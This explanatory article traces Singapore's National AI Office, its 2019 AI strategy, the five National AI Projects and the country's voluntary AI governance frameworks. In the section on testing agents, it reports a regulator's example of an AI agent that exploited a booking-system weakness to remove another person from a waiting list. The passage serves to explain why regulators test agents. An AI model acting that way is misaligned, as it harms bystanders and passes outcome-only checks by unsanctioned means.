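# Singapore's National AI Office, 2019 to 2023, and what replaced it

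## What the office was and where it stood in government

The National AI Office was a coordinating unit in the Singapore government. It opened on 1 October 2019 to set the country's agenda for artificial intelligence and to carry out the first National AI Strategy, which came out six weeks later. It belonged to the Smart Nation and Digital Government Office (SNDGO), a policy office under the Prime Minister that ran the "Smart Nation" programme of digital technology in public life. The name was still in use on 4 December 2023, when the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI) page *Conference Director* (2023) listed Weng Wanyi as director of the National AI Office. By then the government had merged SNDGO into a larger Smart Nation Group. By mid-2024 the Singapore Government Directory's *National AI Group* entry listed a unit with that new name under the communications ministry.

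Two other bodies are easy to mistake for the National AI Office. The National Research Foundation, the government's research policy body, established AI Singapore in 2017 as a national research and talent programme with its own chairman and projects. In *Appointment of New Executive Chairman of AI Singapore* (2026), the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), which now handles Singapore's AI policy, describes the programme as a joint initiative of three bodies. SNDGO, the office's parent, used to be one of them. Malaysia later set up a separate body that is also called the National AI Office.

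### The structure the office joined

The office became part of SNDGO less than two and a half years after the government formed SNDGO on 1 May 2017. SNDGO brought together staff from the Digital Government Directorate of the Ministry of Finance, the Government Technology Policy department of the Ministry of Communications and Information (MCI), and the Smart Nation Programme Office, which was already under the Prime Minister. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *Formation of The Smart Nation and Digital Government Group* (2017), the aim was a government "more integrated and responsive" in its digital work.

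The same reorganisation moved the Government Technology Agency (GovTech) from MCI to the Prime Minister's Office as SNDGO's implementing agency, building the systems to carry out SNDGO's policy. One civil servant, Ng Chee Khern, led both bodies as permanent secretary, the most senior official, and also chaired GovTech's board. Ng reported to a committee of ministers led by Teo Chee Hean, then a deputy prime minister. Its members included the ministers responsible for communications and for the Smart Nation programme. A unit inside SNDGO therefore had ready access to several ministers and to the agency that employed the engineers.

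Three agencies come up repeatedly in the office's history. GovTech develops digital services and platforms for public agencies, according to its *Formation of the Smart Nation and Digital Government Group* (2017). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) develops and regulates the information technology, telecoms and media sectors, and it issues most of the guidance on AI governance for companies. AI Singapore brings research institutions and companies together to do AI research, build tools and train engineers.

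### What the founding documents contain

The government was thinking about how to coordinate AI work before it set up the office. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of Smart Nation, spoke about the country's AI plans in the 2019 budget debate, and OpenGov Asia's *Government plan an inter-agency taskforce to assess how Singapore develops AI capabilities* (2019) mentions a planned taskforce in its title. It is unclear whether that taskforce grew into the office.

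Heng Swee Keat, then a deputy prime minister, launched the National Artificial Intelligence Strategy at a technology conference on 13 November 2019. MDDI's announcement, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy Unveiled* (2019), discusses the office only in its final paragraph. That paragraph gives the office's start date, parent body and mandate, which was to set the country's AI agenda and "catalyse efforts" among researchers, companies and public agencies on national priorities.

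Smart Nation Singapore's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* adds very little about the office, which it mentions in only two places in more than eighty pages. The executive summary gives the office one extra task, to "partner the research community and industry" in carrying out the strategy. A passage near the end repeats the mandate from the press release almost word for word, then turns to how companies and workers can take part. The strategy does not describe the office's teams or deadlines, or what it should do if a ministry disagreed with it. A second announcement six days later, MDDI's *Singapore Sets Sights To Be A Global Hub* (2019), uses "drive" for the office's role in the agenda, where the first used "set".

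The evidence supports describing the office as the unit that had to carry out the strategy, not as its author. Global Government Forum's *Singapore AI strategy signals launch of dedicated unit* (2019) reported on 25 November that the government was about to create the office, but it had already existed for nearly eight weeks. It was only six weeks old when the strategy appeared, which is little time to write a plan of that length. SNDGO holds the copyright, and Global Government Forum named SNDGO as the developer. Some of the same officials may, however, have drafted the plan and then moved into the office.

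### How the first strategy worked

The first strategy, NAIS 1.0, aimed to make Singapore "a leader in developing and deploying scalable, impactful AI solutions" by 2030, in sectors that mattered to its citizens and businesses. Its emphasis was on deployment. In the foreword, Lee Hsien Loong, then prime minister, conceded that a small country lacks large markets and a large research base. The strategy therefore called for Singapore to build world-class capability in a few fields, use other countries' advances in the rest, and be good at putting AI to work. According to NAIS 1.0, the usual bottleneck was the ability to redesign processes, systems and regulation around the technology, rather than the technology itself.

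Singapore's National AI Strategy identified nine key sectors: transport and logistics, manufacturing, finance, safety and security, cybersecurity, smart cities and estates, healthcare, education, and government. At launch, five of these received a National AI Project, meaning a government-backed use of AI on a named public problem. The projects covered freight planning, municipal services, chronic disease, personalised education and border clearance. Manufacturing, finance, cybersecurity and government had no project yet, though the strategy promised more.

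Each project was supposed to go through what the planners called the "AI deployment loop":

- Problem definition is the work of finding and scoping a problem in government, industry or society that AI could help to solve. The measure here is how well the team does it.
- Development and testing covers the design and prototyping of algorithms for that problem. Here the measure is speed.
- Scaling means turning a tested prototype into a working service, extending it to more users and continuing to improve it. The measure is again quality.

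Lessons from each stage were meant to inform the others, so that each cycle would take less time than the last. Little of this is specific to AI, and many software teams would recognise it. Only the middle stage is mainly technical, while the other two depend on the ministries, companies and public agencies that have the problem and would have to change how they work.

Alongside the projects, NAIS 1.0 had five "enablers", the conditions that any use of AI would need. The table gives the aim of each, with examples of the bodies whose work Smart Nation Singapore describes under it.

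| Enabler | Aim | Bodies with work under it |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership between research, industry and government (the "triple helix") | Move research into commercial and public use faster | National Research Foundation, AI Singapore, IMDA, the research agency A*STAR |
| AI talent and education | Make up a shortfall in the number and quality of AI workers | AI Singapore, SkillsFuture Singapore, Economic Development Board, Enterprise Singapore |
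| Data architecture | Give quick and secure access to good data across sectors | IMDA, SNDGO |
| Progressive and trusted environment | Strengthen trust in AI so that people will test and use it | Monetary Authority of Singapore, Intellectual Property Office, an advisory council on AI ethics |
| International collaboration | Take part in setting standards and run joint projects abroad | AI Singapore, with French research institutes |

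The right-hand column does not list the office because the chapter on the enablers does not mention it. Almost every concrete scheme in NAIS 1.0 already had an organisation responsible for it.

### Why the plan needed a coordinator

The work had so many owners that someone had to coordinate it. Municipal services alone involved 10 government agencies and 16 town councils. Freight was even harder to coordinate because the port operators, hauliers and container depots were mostly private businesses whose systems did not connect to one another.

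SMU City Perspectives' *Singapore's national AI strategy* reports an undated talk to Singapore Management University students in which Huang Jue Jing, a senior assistant director at the office, used freight as an example. A truck takes a container from a warehouse to the port and usually returns with an empty one, so the haulier earns money in only one direction. If companies shared their data, software could find the truck a paying load for the return trip. Huang said the office's first step was therefore to persuade the companies to share it. A haulier that shares data before its competitors do takes a risk and benefits only once they join in, which is a reason for a third party to bring them together.

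The enablers raised a similar problem inside government. All five projects needed data, and the plan was to consolidate each project's data first and to set rules for sharing it. If each ministry had written its own rules, the health and freight projects could easily have ended up with incompatible ones. Huang thought Singapore's small size and single layer of government were an advantage here. There were no provinces to bring on board, but a single layer of government can still contain many ministries, each with its own budget and priorities. Huang also hoped the projects would "link up certain stakeholders that previously we didn't know should be cooperating".

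### Powers, money and leadership

On paper, the office had no power to compel anyone. Its mandate was to set an agenda, catalyse, partner and drive. The two founding documents mention no statutory basis for it, no power to license, inspect or punish, and no right to give orders to other agencies. It was a unit within a policy office, whereas GovTech is a statutory board with its own legal existence.

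The communications ministry answered for AI regulation in parliament. In March 2020 Leon Perera, a member of parliament, asked the communications minister whether the government was considering binding rules for AI systems. MCI (2020) replied that it had no immediate plans for new laws and pointed to voluntary guidance it had launched. Perera had put the question to that ministry, so the reply does not prove that the office had no say in regulation.

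Any influence the office had must have come largely from its position in government. Its reporting line does not seem to be public, but that of its successor unit is. An undated job notice, Smart Nation Singapore's *Manager / Senior Manager (Government AI), AI Group*, places that group under the permanent secretary for Smart Nation, who reports to a committee of ministers. The advertised work includes finding policy, technical and financial support for agencies and helping them to "resolve roadblocks". Given its position, the office probably worked in much the same way, though this is an inference from a later unit.

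There is no public budget for the office. The Ministry of Finance's *Head U Prime Minister's Office* (2021) divides the spending of the Prime Minister's Office for the 2021 financial year into ten programmes. SNDGO, GovTech and the National Research Foundation each have one, but the National AI Office does not. The summary of SNDGO's work does not mention AI, although GovTech's does. The office's costs were presumably included in SNDGO's.

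SNDGO's own figures limit how large the office could have been. An annex from the Ministry of Finance (2021) gives SNDGO's spending as S$79.1 million in the 2019 financial year, which included the office's first six months, and an estimated S$121.6 million in 2021. Permanent staff rose from 78 to an estimated 149 over the same period. Unless the office borrowed people from other agencies, it had only some of those 149 staff, and SNDGO was also responsible for the whole of digital government. The annex has no breakdown to show whether AI accounted for the growth. GovTech's estimates for 2021 were S$527.6 million in spending and 3,610 staff.

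A much bigger sum in the 2019 announcements, S$500 million, was money the government had already committed to AI research, innovation and enterprise under its Research, Innovation and Enterprise 2020 Plan. MDDI called it an "existing" investment on the day of the launch. Global Government Forum wrongly reported that the strategy "allocates" it to the nine priority sectors. Research aimed at those sectors was one part of the portfolio, and the rest was fundamental research and work on making AI easier to adopt. A further S$200 million was to go to supercomputers and faster networks over five years. Nothing in the founding documents gives the office control over either sum.

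The office's leadership is almost as hard to trace. The November 2019 launch announcement names no head of the office and lists two press contacts, both from another part of SNDGO. The earliest publicly named director seems to be Weng, in December 2023, more than four years after the office opened. Weng, a former police officer, also ran the Government Data Division at the time. Apart from Huang, one of the few staff members with a public profile is Bryan Lim, a senior manager (World Economic Forum, *Bryan Lim*).

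## The National AI Projects: what was promised and what was delivered

The office had no public budget and no legal powers, so the five National AI Projects are the best place to look for its results. In the 2019 strategy, Smart Nation Singapore spent a few pages on each project, describing the problem, objective, expected benefits and some first steps, but named no lead agency for any of them. The lead agencies in the table come from later sources.

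| Project | Who did the work | First step promised in 2019 | Date promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freight planning | Not named | Explore a shared data exchange for planning truck trips, starting with the seaport | None |
| Municipal services | Municipal Services Office, GovTech | A chatbot that takes residents' reports and finds the right agency | None |
| Chronic disease | Public eye researchers, the company EyRIS, the health technology agency IHiS | Deploy SELENA+, software that reads photographs of the retina | None |
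| Personalised education | Ministry of Education, GovTech | Pilot automated marking in English and adaptive learning in mathematics | 2020 and 2022 |
| Border clearance | Immigration & Checkpoints Authority (ICA) | Explore AI that assesses travellers' risk before they arrive | None |

Only the education project had dates, so it is the only one that can be judged on whether it was delivered on time. Two of the first steps for the other projects were promises to "explore" something, which are easy to meet.

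### Freight planning

The freight project was meant to find loads for empty trucks and shorten queues at ports and container depots. Software would pool jobs from different companies and assign them to trucks as conditions changed. The planners scheduled data exchange before the AI, and the seaport before airports and land crossings.

Smart Nation Singapore's *National AI Strategy*, an infographic from November 2021, lists two freight platforms, SmartBooking and iBOX, under the heading "AI Projects Deployed". The platforms were meant to let ports, depots and other transport nodes exchange data, and to improve the use of trucks and workers. The infographic gives no figures for companies, trips or hours saved, and it describes the platforms without mentioning machine learning. The government may have deployed the data exchange before much AI was running on it, which would fit the original plan.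 Testing whether the project worked would require comparing the share of empty return trips before and after deployment.

### Municipal services and the Kaki chatbot

In 2019, government agencies were receiving more than one million municipal feedback cases a year about problems such as litter, broken lights and damaged footpaths. Residents often left out details that agencies needed, so officials had to call them back. Many residents also did not know which agency to contact. The strategy's first step was a chatbot, and it also proposed sensors to predict faults in lifts.

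The Municipal Services Office, which the government set up in 2014 as a single point of contact for such complaints, developed the chatbot with GovTech. GovTech's *Developing the OneService chatbot to improve municipal services* (2021) explains how it works. The first model classifies the complaint. Engineers trained it on more than 160,000 reports from an existing app, which officers had already labelled by type, and it chose the right type 80 per cent of the time. A second model picks out details such as the time and place. No labels existed for these details, so staff labelled 5,600 cases by hand, and the model reached 85 per cent accuracy. The resident then checks the form and adds anything missing.

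Finally, the software chooses an agency. The text is often not enough, because responsibility can depend on who manages the land. For example, the town council prunes trees in a housing estate, while the parks board prunes those in a park. The software therefore also uses the location and any photographs, and it sent 85 per cent of cases to the right agency. The same data would have improved the first step by 2 to 3 per cent, but the engineers didn't use it in that step because residents would have had to wait longer for a reply.

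At that accuracy, the chatbot would have sent about 150,000 cases a year to the wrong agency if it had handled all one million. That may still be better than residents choosing for themselves, but GovTech gives no error rate for the older channels. GovTech's figures also come from development, before the public beta began in July 2021. The Municipal Services Office offered a live agent during office hours for cases the chatbot could not classify, according to its launch release, *New AI-powered OneService Chatbot for easy reporting of municipal issues*.

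The chatbot, named Kaki, started on WhatsApp and Telegram and reached Instagram in 2023, according to the Centre for Liveable Cities' *Box Story*. GovTech's *Kaki-2o*, a 2025 proposal for a successor, cites a survey in which only 56 per cent of residents knew about the digital reporting channels. The proposal's team had a reason to stress the problem, but low awareness does limit how much a chatbot can help. Measuring Kaki against the 2019 baseline would require the number of cases it handles each year and the time agencies take to close them, but neither figure seems to be public.

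### Chronic disease and SELENA+

SELENA+ is the best documented of the projects, and its history can be followed through each stage of the deployment loop. It screens for three eye diseases: diabetic retinopathy, which damages the blood vessels of the retina; glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve; and age-related macular degeneration, which destroys central vision.

Clinicians had identified diabetic retinopathy as a problem long before the strategy. It develops in 20 to 40 per cent of diabetes patients, according to *Two Singapore public healthcare AI applications for national screening programs* (Ta, Goh and colleagues, 2022). Without treatment, 5 to 10 per cent of all diabetics suffer severe sight loss. Singapore started a national screening programme in 2010, in which nurses photographed patients' eyes at local clinics and trained technicians graded the images at a central reading centre.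 One technician looked at each image, and a more skilled one confirmed any suspicious cases. Annual screenings, all of which needed human graders, rose from about 2,200 in 2010 to more than 100,000 by 2019.

The Singapore National Eye Centre, the Singapore Eye Research Institute and the National University of Singapore began working on automated image reading in the early 2000s. They trained SELENA+, which combines three neural networks, on images that the screening programme collected between 2010 and 2013. A large field trial began in November 2018, eleven months before the National AI Office opened. By then IHiS, the national health technology agency, had joined to connect the cameras, networks and hospital systems, and the core developers had founded EyRIS to turn the software into a product.

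The trial compared SELENA+ with human graders on 38,215 cases from six polyclinics (public primary care clinics). In a 2021 parliamentary reply, *Efficacy of the SELENA+ system*, Singapore's Ministry of Health said a preliminary analysis had found the system's accuracy "comparable to current standard of care" for sight-threatening retinopathy, suspected glaucoma and late macular degeneration.

The scaling stage of SELENA+ took place during the office's lifetime. A second trial phase added six polyclinics from December 2020 and tested milder cases. According to Ta and colleagues, full deployment began in January 2022, at all 23 polyclinics and some other sites. SELENA+ replaced the technicians who made the first check, while the more skilled graders still reviewed every case it flagged.

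Keeping those graders turned out to be cheaper than removing them. *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, a 2025 review, lists the inputs and results of a cost model for Singapore:

| Screening method | Diseased cases detected | Healthy cases correctly cleared | Cost per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human graders only | 89.9% | 99.2% | $77 |
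| SELENA+ with human review | 89.9% | 99.6% | $62 |
| SELENA+ alone | 89.9% | 81.8% | $66 |

For every 1,000 people without the disease, the software alone would send about 182 to a specialist unnecessarily, compared with about four with human review. The specialists' time costs more than the graders'. These costs are modelled, not savings recorded in the clinics' accounts. The strategy claimed that SELENA+ was as accurate as human graders. The first trial supports that claim for serious disease, but in the cost model SELENA+ matches human graders overall only when a human checks its positive results.

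The strategy also claimed that SELENA+ could raise graders' productivity by "up to 70 per cent". Later figures measure the reduction in workload instead. *About SELENA+*, from Synapxe (formerly IHiS), still describes a reduction of up to 50 per cent as potential, while SingHealth's *Are digital technologies in medicine truly more efficient for health economic outcomes* gives a reduction of more than 50 per cent. Taken literally, a 70 per cent rise in productivity would cut the work per patient by only about 41 per cent, so the later figures are larger. The strategy's planners may have meant a 70 per cent saving in time.

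Ta and colleagues found that almost all SELENA+ reports reach the care provider within 30 minutes, and 66 per cent within 15. But most of the improvement in waiting times came before SELENA+. Patients commonly waited two to three weeks for a report before the national programme began, and the programme's human graders cut that to a day, and often to an hour.

The 2021 infographic projected that SELENA+ would screen 120,000 patients a year at all 22 polyclinics. The programme was already screening more than 100,000 people a year with human graders, so SELENA+ would mainly change how the images were read, not how many people were screened.

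It is also somewhat unclear when the rollout finished. HealthXchange's undated article *Diabetes S'pore to deploy AI system for screening of patients* reports that SELENA+ had processed all polyclinic diabetic eye screenings "since last month", which supports full deployment. But *Extending the diabetic retinopathy screening intervals in Singapore*, a March 2024 paper, dates the system's arrival at its four study sites to that year. Either the rollout was less even than the January 2022 date suggests, or the paper's wording was out of date.

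The clinical study *Artificial intelligence in diabetic retinopathy screening* tested a version of the software built into a handheld camera. The software found signs of retinopathy in 121 of 125 patients who had it and none in 122 of 126 people without diabetes. These are good results, but the task was easier than the one in the polyclinics, which have to separate diabetics with the disease from diabetics without it. The polyclinics also photograph their patients with different equipment.

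SELENA+ is also only part of what the project promised. It detects existing eye disease, but the project was called "chronic disease prediction and management" and was also meant to provide personal risk scores, help for doctors planning care and reminders for patients. The strategy's next step was to predict heart disease from the same retinal images. Ta and colleagues described that work as exploratory in 2022, and Synapxe still lists it as a future development.

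### Personalised education

In education, the strategy promised an automated marking system for English, with a pilot in selected schools in 2020, and an adaptive learning system for mathematics, with a pilot by 2022. Both would run on the Student Learning Space, the national online learning platform. The strategy set no date for a third idea, an AI "learning companion" to motivate pupils.

Adaptive learning software, which uses a pupil's answers to choose what to teach next, roughly kept to its schedule. Singapore's Ministry of Education (2021) told parliament that a few schools would try it in 2022 as part of the National AI Strategy. The ministry's entry in an international project list, ITU's *AIEd Initiatives in Singapore Student Learning Space*, confirms that the software offered selected mathematics topics for the last two years of primary school from 2022 to 2023. National use in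 primary schools followed a two-year pilot in 33 schools, according to the Bangkok Post's *Singapore introduces AI in classrooms*. A teacher told the newspaper that pupils used the system for only part of their five hours of mathematics a week.

The 2019 strategy named upper primary and lower secondary mathematics as the platform's subjects, but the Ministry of Education's *Adaptive Learning System* page lists upper primary mathematics and upper secondary geography.

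The marking system arrived later than promised and was less ambitious. It is unclear whether the pilot promised for 2020 took place. In November 2021 a member of parliament was still calling the system "proposed" and asked how the Ministry of Education would protect creativity in pupils' writing. The ministry's reply, *Automated Marking System* (2021), described a tool that comments on spelling and grammar and leaves style, tone and persuasiveness to teachers. The tool reached the platform in December 2023, three years after the pilot was due. A second tool, launched the same month, suggests marks and comments for short answers, and teachers can edit these suggestions.

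The 2019 plan also called for the software to assess essays. Dropping that may have been sensible, because a grammar checker's mistake does less harm than a wrong grade. But it means teachers still do most of the essay marking, the routine work the project was supposed to reduce.

By November 2025 students had access to the adaptive system, the feedback tools and a tool that evaluates speech, according to Singapore's Ministry of Education (2025). An outside reviewer, the International Society for Technology in Education, assessed the whole platform against its standards for learning science, user experience, accessibility and content quality in *Singapore Student Learning Space Official Findings Report December 2025* (2025). Neither access nor a good score on those standards would show that pupils who use the AI tools learn more than pupils who do not. That would take a comparison of the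 two groups' results.

### Border clearance

The border project had the boldest target of the five, "100% automated immigration clearance for all travellers", including first-time visitors. Singaporeans and departing visitors would not need to show a passport.

The Immigration & Checkpoints Authority considers the target for travellers met. Its *Advancing the Next Chapter of the New Clearance Concept (NCC)* (2026) reports that since May 2024 all arriving foreign visitors have been able to use automated lanes without enrolling first, and that Singapore is probably the first country to offer this. Residents and departing visitors can pass through Changi Airport with only a face and iris scan.

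Most people enter or leave Singapore by land, and the same release shows that those in cars and cargo vehicles still go through lanes staffed by officers. In 2025, 19.7 million cars and 2.7 million lorries and vans crossed, according to the Immigration & Checkpoints Authority's *ICA Annual Statistics 2025* (2026). ICA plans to automate these lanes from early 2027, starting at one of its two land checkpoints. In February 2026 it had planned to start at the end of 2026. The target is therefore met at airports and ferry terminals and for bus passengers and motorcyclists, but not for people in cars and cargo vehicles.

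ICA's most prominent figure is that about 127 million of the 245 million travellers it cleared in 2025, just over half, did not have to present a passport. This does not measure automation, because a family in a car can use a QR code instead of passports and still be cleared by an officer, and a foreign visitor arriving by air can use an automated lane with a passport. During 2025, take-up of QR codes rose from 28 to 60 per cent among bus passengers, but only from 68 to 69 per cent among car travellers.

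The Immigration & Checkpoints Authority compared the March school holidays of 2024 and 2025 and found that QR codes let it clear about 10 per cent more travellers an hour at the land checkpoints. This gain is hard to credit to AI, because QR codes save time by replacing the passport scan, a change that needs no machine learning.

The first step in the 2019 strategy was about risk assessment, and ICA did build what the strategy described. Its Integrated Targeting Centre uses information sent in advance to pick out travellers for closer checks. The number of foreigners refused entry rose 38 per cent, from 33,100 in 2024 to 45,700 in 2025, while traveller numbers grew 6 per cent. ICA credits both the centre and the officers it moved from counters to interviewing. Better targeting probably explains some of the rise, but stricter decisions or a change in who was travelling would produce the same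 pattern.

### The November 2021 expansion

In November 2021 the government added national AI programmes in two of the sectors that had started without a project, government and finance.

The programme in government included an AI assistant for urban planners, a platform called JumpStart that recommends jobs and training, and a set of AI products that any agency could use. In finance, NovA! was meant to assess companies' environmental impact and spot emerging environmental risks, and COSMIC was meant to let institutions share data to fight money laundering and terrorism financing. As with freight, the description of COSMIC covers data sharing but not what the AI would do. These were plans when Smart Nation Singapore announced them, and the infographic included no targets or dates.

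The government also added S$180 million for AI research under its research plan for the years to 2025. The money was for fundamental research, turning research into products, and joint work with companies. It was not a budget for the National AI Projects or the office.

### How much credit belongs to the office

The agencies and researchers who built these systems can clearly claim credit for them. SELENA+ came from the eye researchers, EyRIS and IHiS. GovTech credits its own teams and the Municipal Services Office for Kaki. The education ministry ran the school tools with GovTech as a partner. ICA presents border automation as its own programme, and its 2026 release mentions neither the strategy nor the National AI Office.

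The lack of any mention of the office is weak evidence against it, since coordinators are seldom mentioned when a service opens. Ministries did report on the projects as parts of one plan, although this doesn't show what the office itself did. The health ministry called SELENA+ a "National AI pilot project" in parliament, and the education ministry placed adaptive learning under the strategy. The office's parent, SNDGO, supplied a press contact for the launch of Kaki.

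The office probably deserves little credit for SELENA+, because SELENA+'s large trial was nearly a year old when the office opened and IHiS was already responsible for connecting the system. The office may have helped it spread faster, but it would probably have spread anyway. The training figures in the 2021 infographic have a similar timing problem, because they include more than 10,000 people placed in technology jobs since 2016, three years before the strategy existed.

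The office could have made the most difference in freight, through the persuasion that Huang described to the students, but freight is the project with the least published detail.

Most of the evidence on all five projects comes from the bodies that run them. Even Ta and colleagues' detailed account of SELENA+ is mainly the work of IHiS staff. The outside checks are narrower, covering a camera with SELENA+ built in, the cost of screening and the design of the school platform. An evaluation of the office would have to compare these projects with similar ones that agencies ran without its help. One example is the model that has predicted repeat admissions across Singapore's public hospitals since April 2017, more than two years before the office opened.

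## Who wrote Singapore's AI governance frameworks

Agencies other than the National AI Office wrote Singapore's main AI governance frameworks, and the first two came out before the office opened. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, released principles for financial companies in 2018. The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), the data protection regulator, published general guidance for companies in January 2019. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) produced much of what followed, and almost all of it is voluntary.

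| Instrument | Author | Date | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEAT principles for finance | MAS, with the financial industry | 2018 | Voluntary |
| Model AI Governance Framework | PDPC | January 2019; second edition January 2020 | Voluntary |
| Veritas, tools for checking models against FEAT | MAS, with partners | In development by November 2019 | Voluntary |
| AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit | IMDA | In use by 2023 | Voluntary |
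| Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI | Unclear; the AI Verify Foundation publishes it | 2024 | Voluntary |
| Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI | IMDA | January 2026; updated May 2026 | Voluntary |
| Guidelines on AI risk management in finance | MAS | October 2026; in effect from October 2027 | Supervisory expectations |

The authorship of the 2024 generative AI framework is the least clear. *Governing AI* (2025), an article in the Singapore civil service journal ETHOS, credits PDPC with the Model Framework and IMDA with AI Verify, but names no author for the generative AI framework. IMDA was probably closely involved, since it set up the AI Verify Foundation.

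FEAT stands for fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. Smart Nation Singapore admitted in the 2019 strategy that financial companies found the principles hard to apply. A bank that wants a fair lending model, for example, has to decide how to measure its fairness. MAS and its partners started Veritas to give banks and insurers tools for that step.

AI Verify does a similar job for companies in any sector. It combines standardised software tests with checks on a company's processes and covers 11 principles, including transparency and explainability. IMDA designed it for older kinds of AI and later added Project Moonshot, a tool for testing large language models.

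By May 2026 the AI Verify Foundation had more than 250 corporate members, according to the Singapore government's update to its second strategy. The foundation also runs a scheme in which independent firms test companies' AI applications. It had covered 30 applications in 14 sectors, a small number compared with the 10,000 smaller companies that the government plans, in the same update, to help adopt AI over three years.

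### What a company should do under the Model Framework

The Model Framework has two guiding principles. Decisions made with AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and AI systems should be "human-centric", which means technically safe or subject to enough human intervention to make them safe. MDDI (2025) said in a parliamentary reply that, to apply these principles, a company should assign named people to oversee its AI, keep humans accountable for decisions that AI informs, and have a process for finding and reducing risks such as bias.

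Suppose a company uses software to rank job applicants. Under the framework, the company would put a manager in charge of the system and have a recruiter, who can overrule the ranking, decide whether to reject someone. It would regularly check whether the software ranks applicants from one group lower than equally qualified applicants from others. It would also tell applicants about the software and be able to explain a low ranking. PDPC's self-assessment guide would help the company compare its practices with the framework.

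A company that did none of this would face no penalty under the framework, but it could still breach Singapore's fair employment guidelines, which hold employers accountable for biased outcomes whether or not a model produced them.

The generative AI framework covers nine areas. Some, such as data, accountability and testing, would be familiar to the company in this example. Others, such as content provenance (showing where a piece of content came from), matter more for systems that produce text and images.

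### What changes for AI agents

An AI agent can plan a task and carry it out in other computer systems with little supervision. In the hiring example, a recruiter can catch a mistake before it harms anyone if the software only ranks applicants, but if an agent also sends the rejection emails, applicants may be harmed before the recruiter notices.

IMDA's agentic framework starts with assessing and limiting the risks, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Companies should also choose points at which the agent must stop for human approval. The Star's *Singapore launches framework to safeguard against rogue AI agents* (2026) gives two examples: when an agent is about to delete data permanently, and when a delivery agent picks a route twice as long as its median distance. The long route is a sign that something may have gone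 wrong, even though it does little harm in itself.

Some users need to know that they are dealing with an agent, what its limits are and how to reach a human. Conventus Law's *Singapore introduces new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* explains that training matters more for people who use agents as tools.

In May 2026 IMDA added to the framework case studies and advice on systems with several agents, agents supplied by other companies, and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it. Automation bias is a serious problem because the framework relies heavily on human approval, and a manager who approves every request adds no protection.

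In October 2026, IMDA followed this with a guide to testing agents. Testers identify the risks, design tests, study the results and logs, and keep monitoring and retesting after the agent goes into use. They should examine everything the agent does during a task as well as the result. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports an example from IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, in which an agent exploited a weakness in a gym's booking system to remove another person from a waiting list. A test that checked only whether the user got a place could have counted this as a success.

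On the same day, the AI Verify Foundation accredited its first five testing firms for one year. Each accreditation covers particular kinds of testing, so a company still has to check that a firm is qualified to test its system.

### The office and the four governance tasks

The National AI Office could have influenced governance through the first strategy, which made a "progressive and trusted environment" one of its five enablers. Smart Nation Singapore listed four governance tasks under that heading, and most can be traced to other bodies.

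- **Frameworks for particular sectors.** MAS did this for finance. The Ministry of Health co-developed guidelines for AI in healthcare, and updated them with the Health Sciences Authority in 2026.
- **Technical tools for explaining AI decisions.** It is unclear who took this on. IMDA's AI Verify is the closest match because explainability is one of its 11 principles.
- **Training and certification in AI ethics.** The strategy gave oversight of this to a new committee of the Singapore Computer Society, a professional body.
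- **Guides for assessing a company's practices against the Model Framework.** PDPC published the self-assessment guide.

The office also had little time to shape the Model Framework. The first edition came out nearly nine months before the office opened, and the second less than four months after. Work on improving the framework had begun by August 2019, when the World Economic Forum held a workshop on it in San Francisco with more than 40 technology executives.

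The industry-led Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data also advised the government on problems with commercial AI that might need new policy or regulation, and advised companies on responsible use. A research programme on AI governance at Singapore Management University had S$4.5 million in funding over five years from 2018, and IMDA helped it find partners.

The available evidence does not show that the office wrote or co-wrote any of these frameworks. The office may still have commented on drafts or helped agencies agree on a common approach, which would fit its mandate.

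### Rules for AI inside government

The government treats its own agencies more strictly than it treats companies. In July 2026 Fadli Fawzi, a member of parliament, asked how the government had tightened the rules on putting its data into AI chatbots. MDDI (2026) replied that technical and contractual safeguards are mandatory and depend on how sensitive the data is. The ministry said this approach, which it had first explained in January 2024, still applied.

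The May 2026 update announces forthcoming guidance on generative AI in the public service, with stronger expectations on security, accountability and oversight for riskier uses. The government has also built two safety tools for public agencies: Litmus, which tests AI systems before they go into use, and Sentinel, which keeps them within set limits while they run.

The office's successor, the National AI Group, seems likely to have written these rules, because a job notice for the group described work on policy support for agencies. But neither the update nor the ministry's reply names the unit responsible.

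GovTech is building an internal registry of the AI agents that agencies use and the officers responsible for each one, according to AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?' Singapore working on safeguards as adoption grows* (2026). GovTech was already experimenting with agents in public services by October 2025.

### Action 13 and the platform for regulators

The second strategy, launched in December 2023, dealt with regulation mainly in Action 13 of its 15 actions. In *Singapore National AI Strategy 2.0* (2023), the Government of Singapore promised to update the Model Framework and AI Verify for newer technology, turn guidelines into technical standards and consider changes to the law. It also promised measures that would vary with the risk and the sector. The strategy's example compares AI that improves a video game with AI that helps managers choose job candidates, where a mistake can do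 more harm because someone may miss out on a job.

Sector-specific rules can easily diverge. A bank that uses AI to hire staff, for example, might have to follow both financial and employment guidance. Action 13 therefore included a "common platform" on which regulators would coordinate and share what they had learned.

It is unclear whether the government set up this platform under that name. By January 2025, MDDI and IMDA had an AI Governance Roundtable, which ETHOS describes as one of several "coordinating platforms" for government agencies. This may well be the promised platform, since its purpose closely matches the promise, but ETHOS does not connect the roundtable to Action 13, and the May 2026 update's chapter on trust mentions neither. There seems to be no public list of the roundtable's members or decisions, so it is hard to judge whether it has kept the sector rules consistent.

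The generative and agentic frameworks delivered the updates promised in Action 13. Singapore is also helping to draft ISO/IEC 42119-8, which would be the first global standard on how to test generative AI. MAS and the health authorities have kept responsibility for their own sectors.

### The argument over voluntary guidance

The main objection to Singapore's frameworks is that they are voluntary. Several members of parliament have pressed the government on this. In February 2026, Cai Yinzhou asked how it would audit AI models for compliance with the Model Framework, and MDDI (2026) replied that testing standards were still developing. In May, Sylvia Lim asked what would turn the agentic framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) said it would watch how each sector used agents and adjust the framework as necessary, but did not say what would prompt enforceable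 standards.

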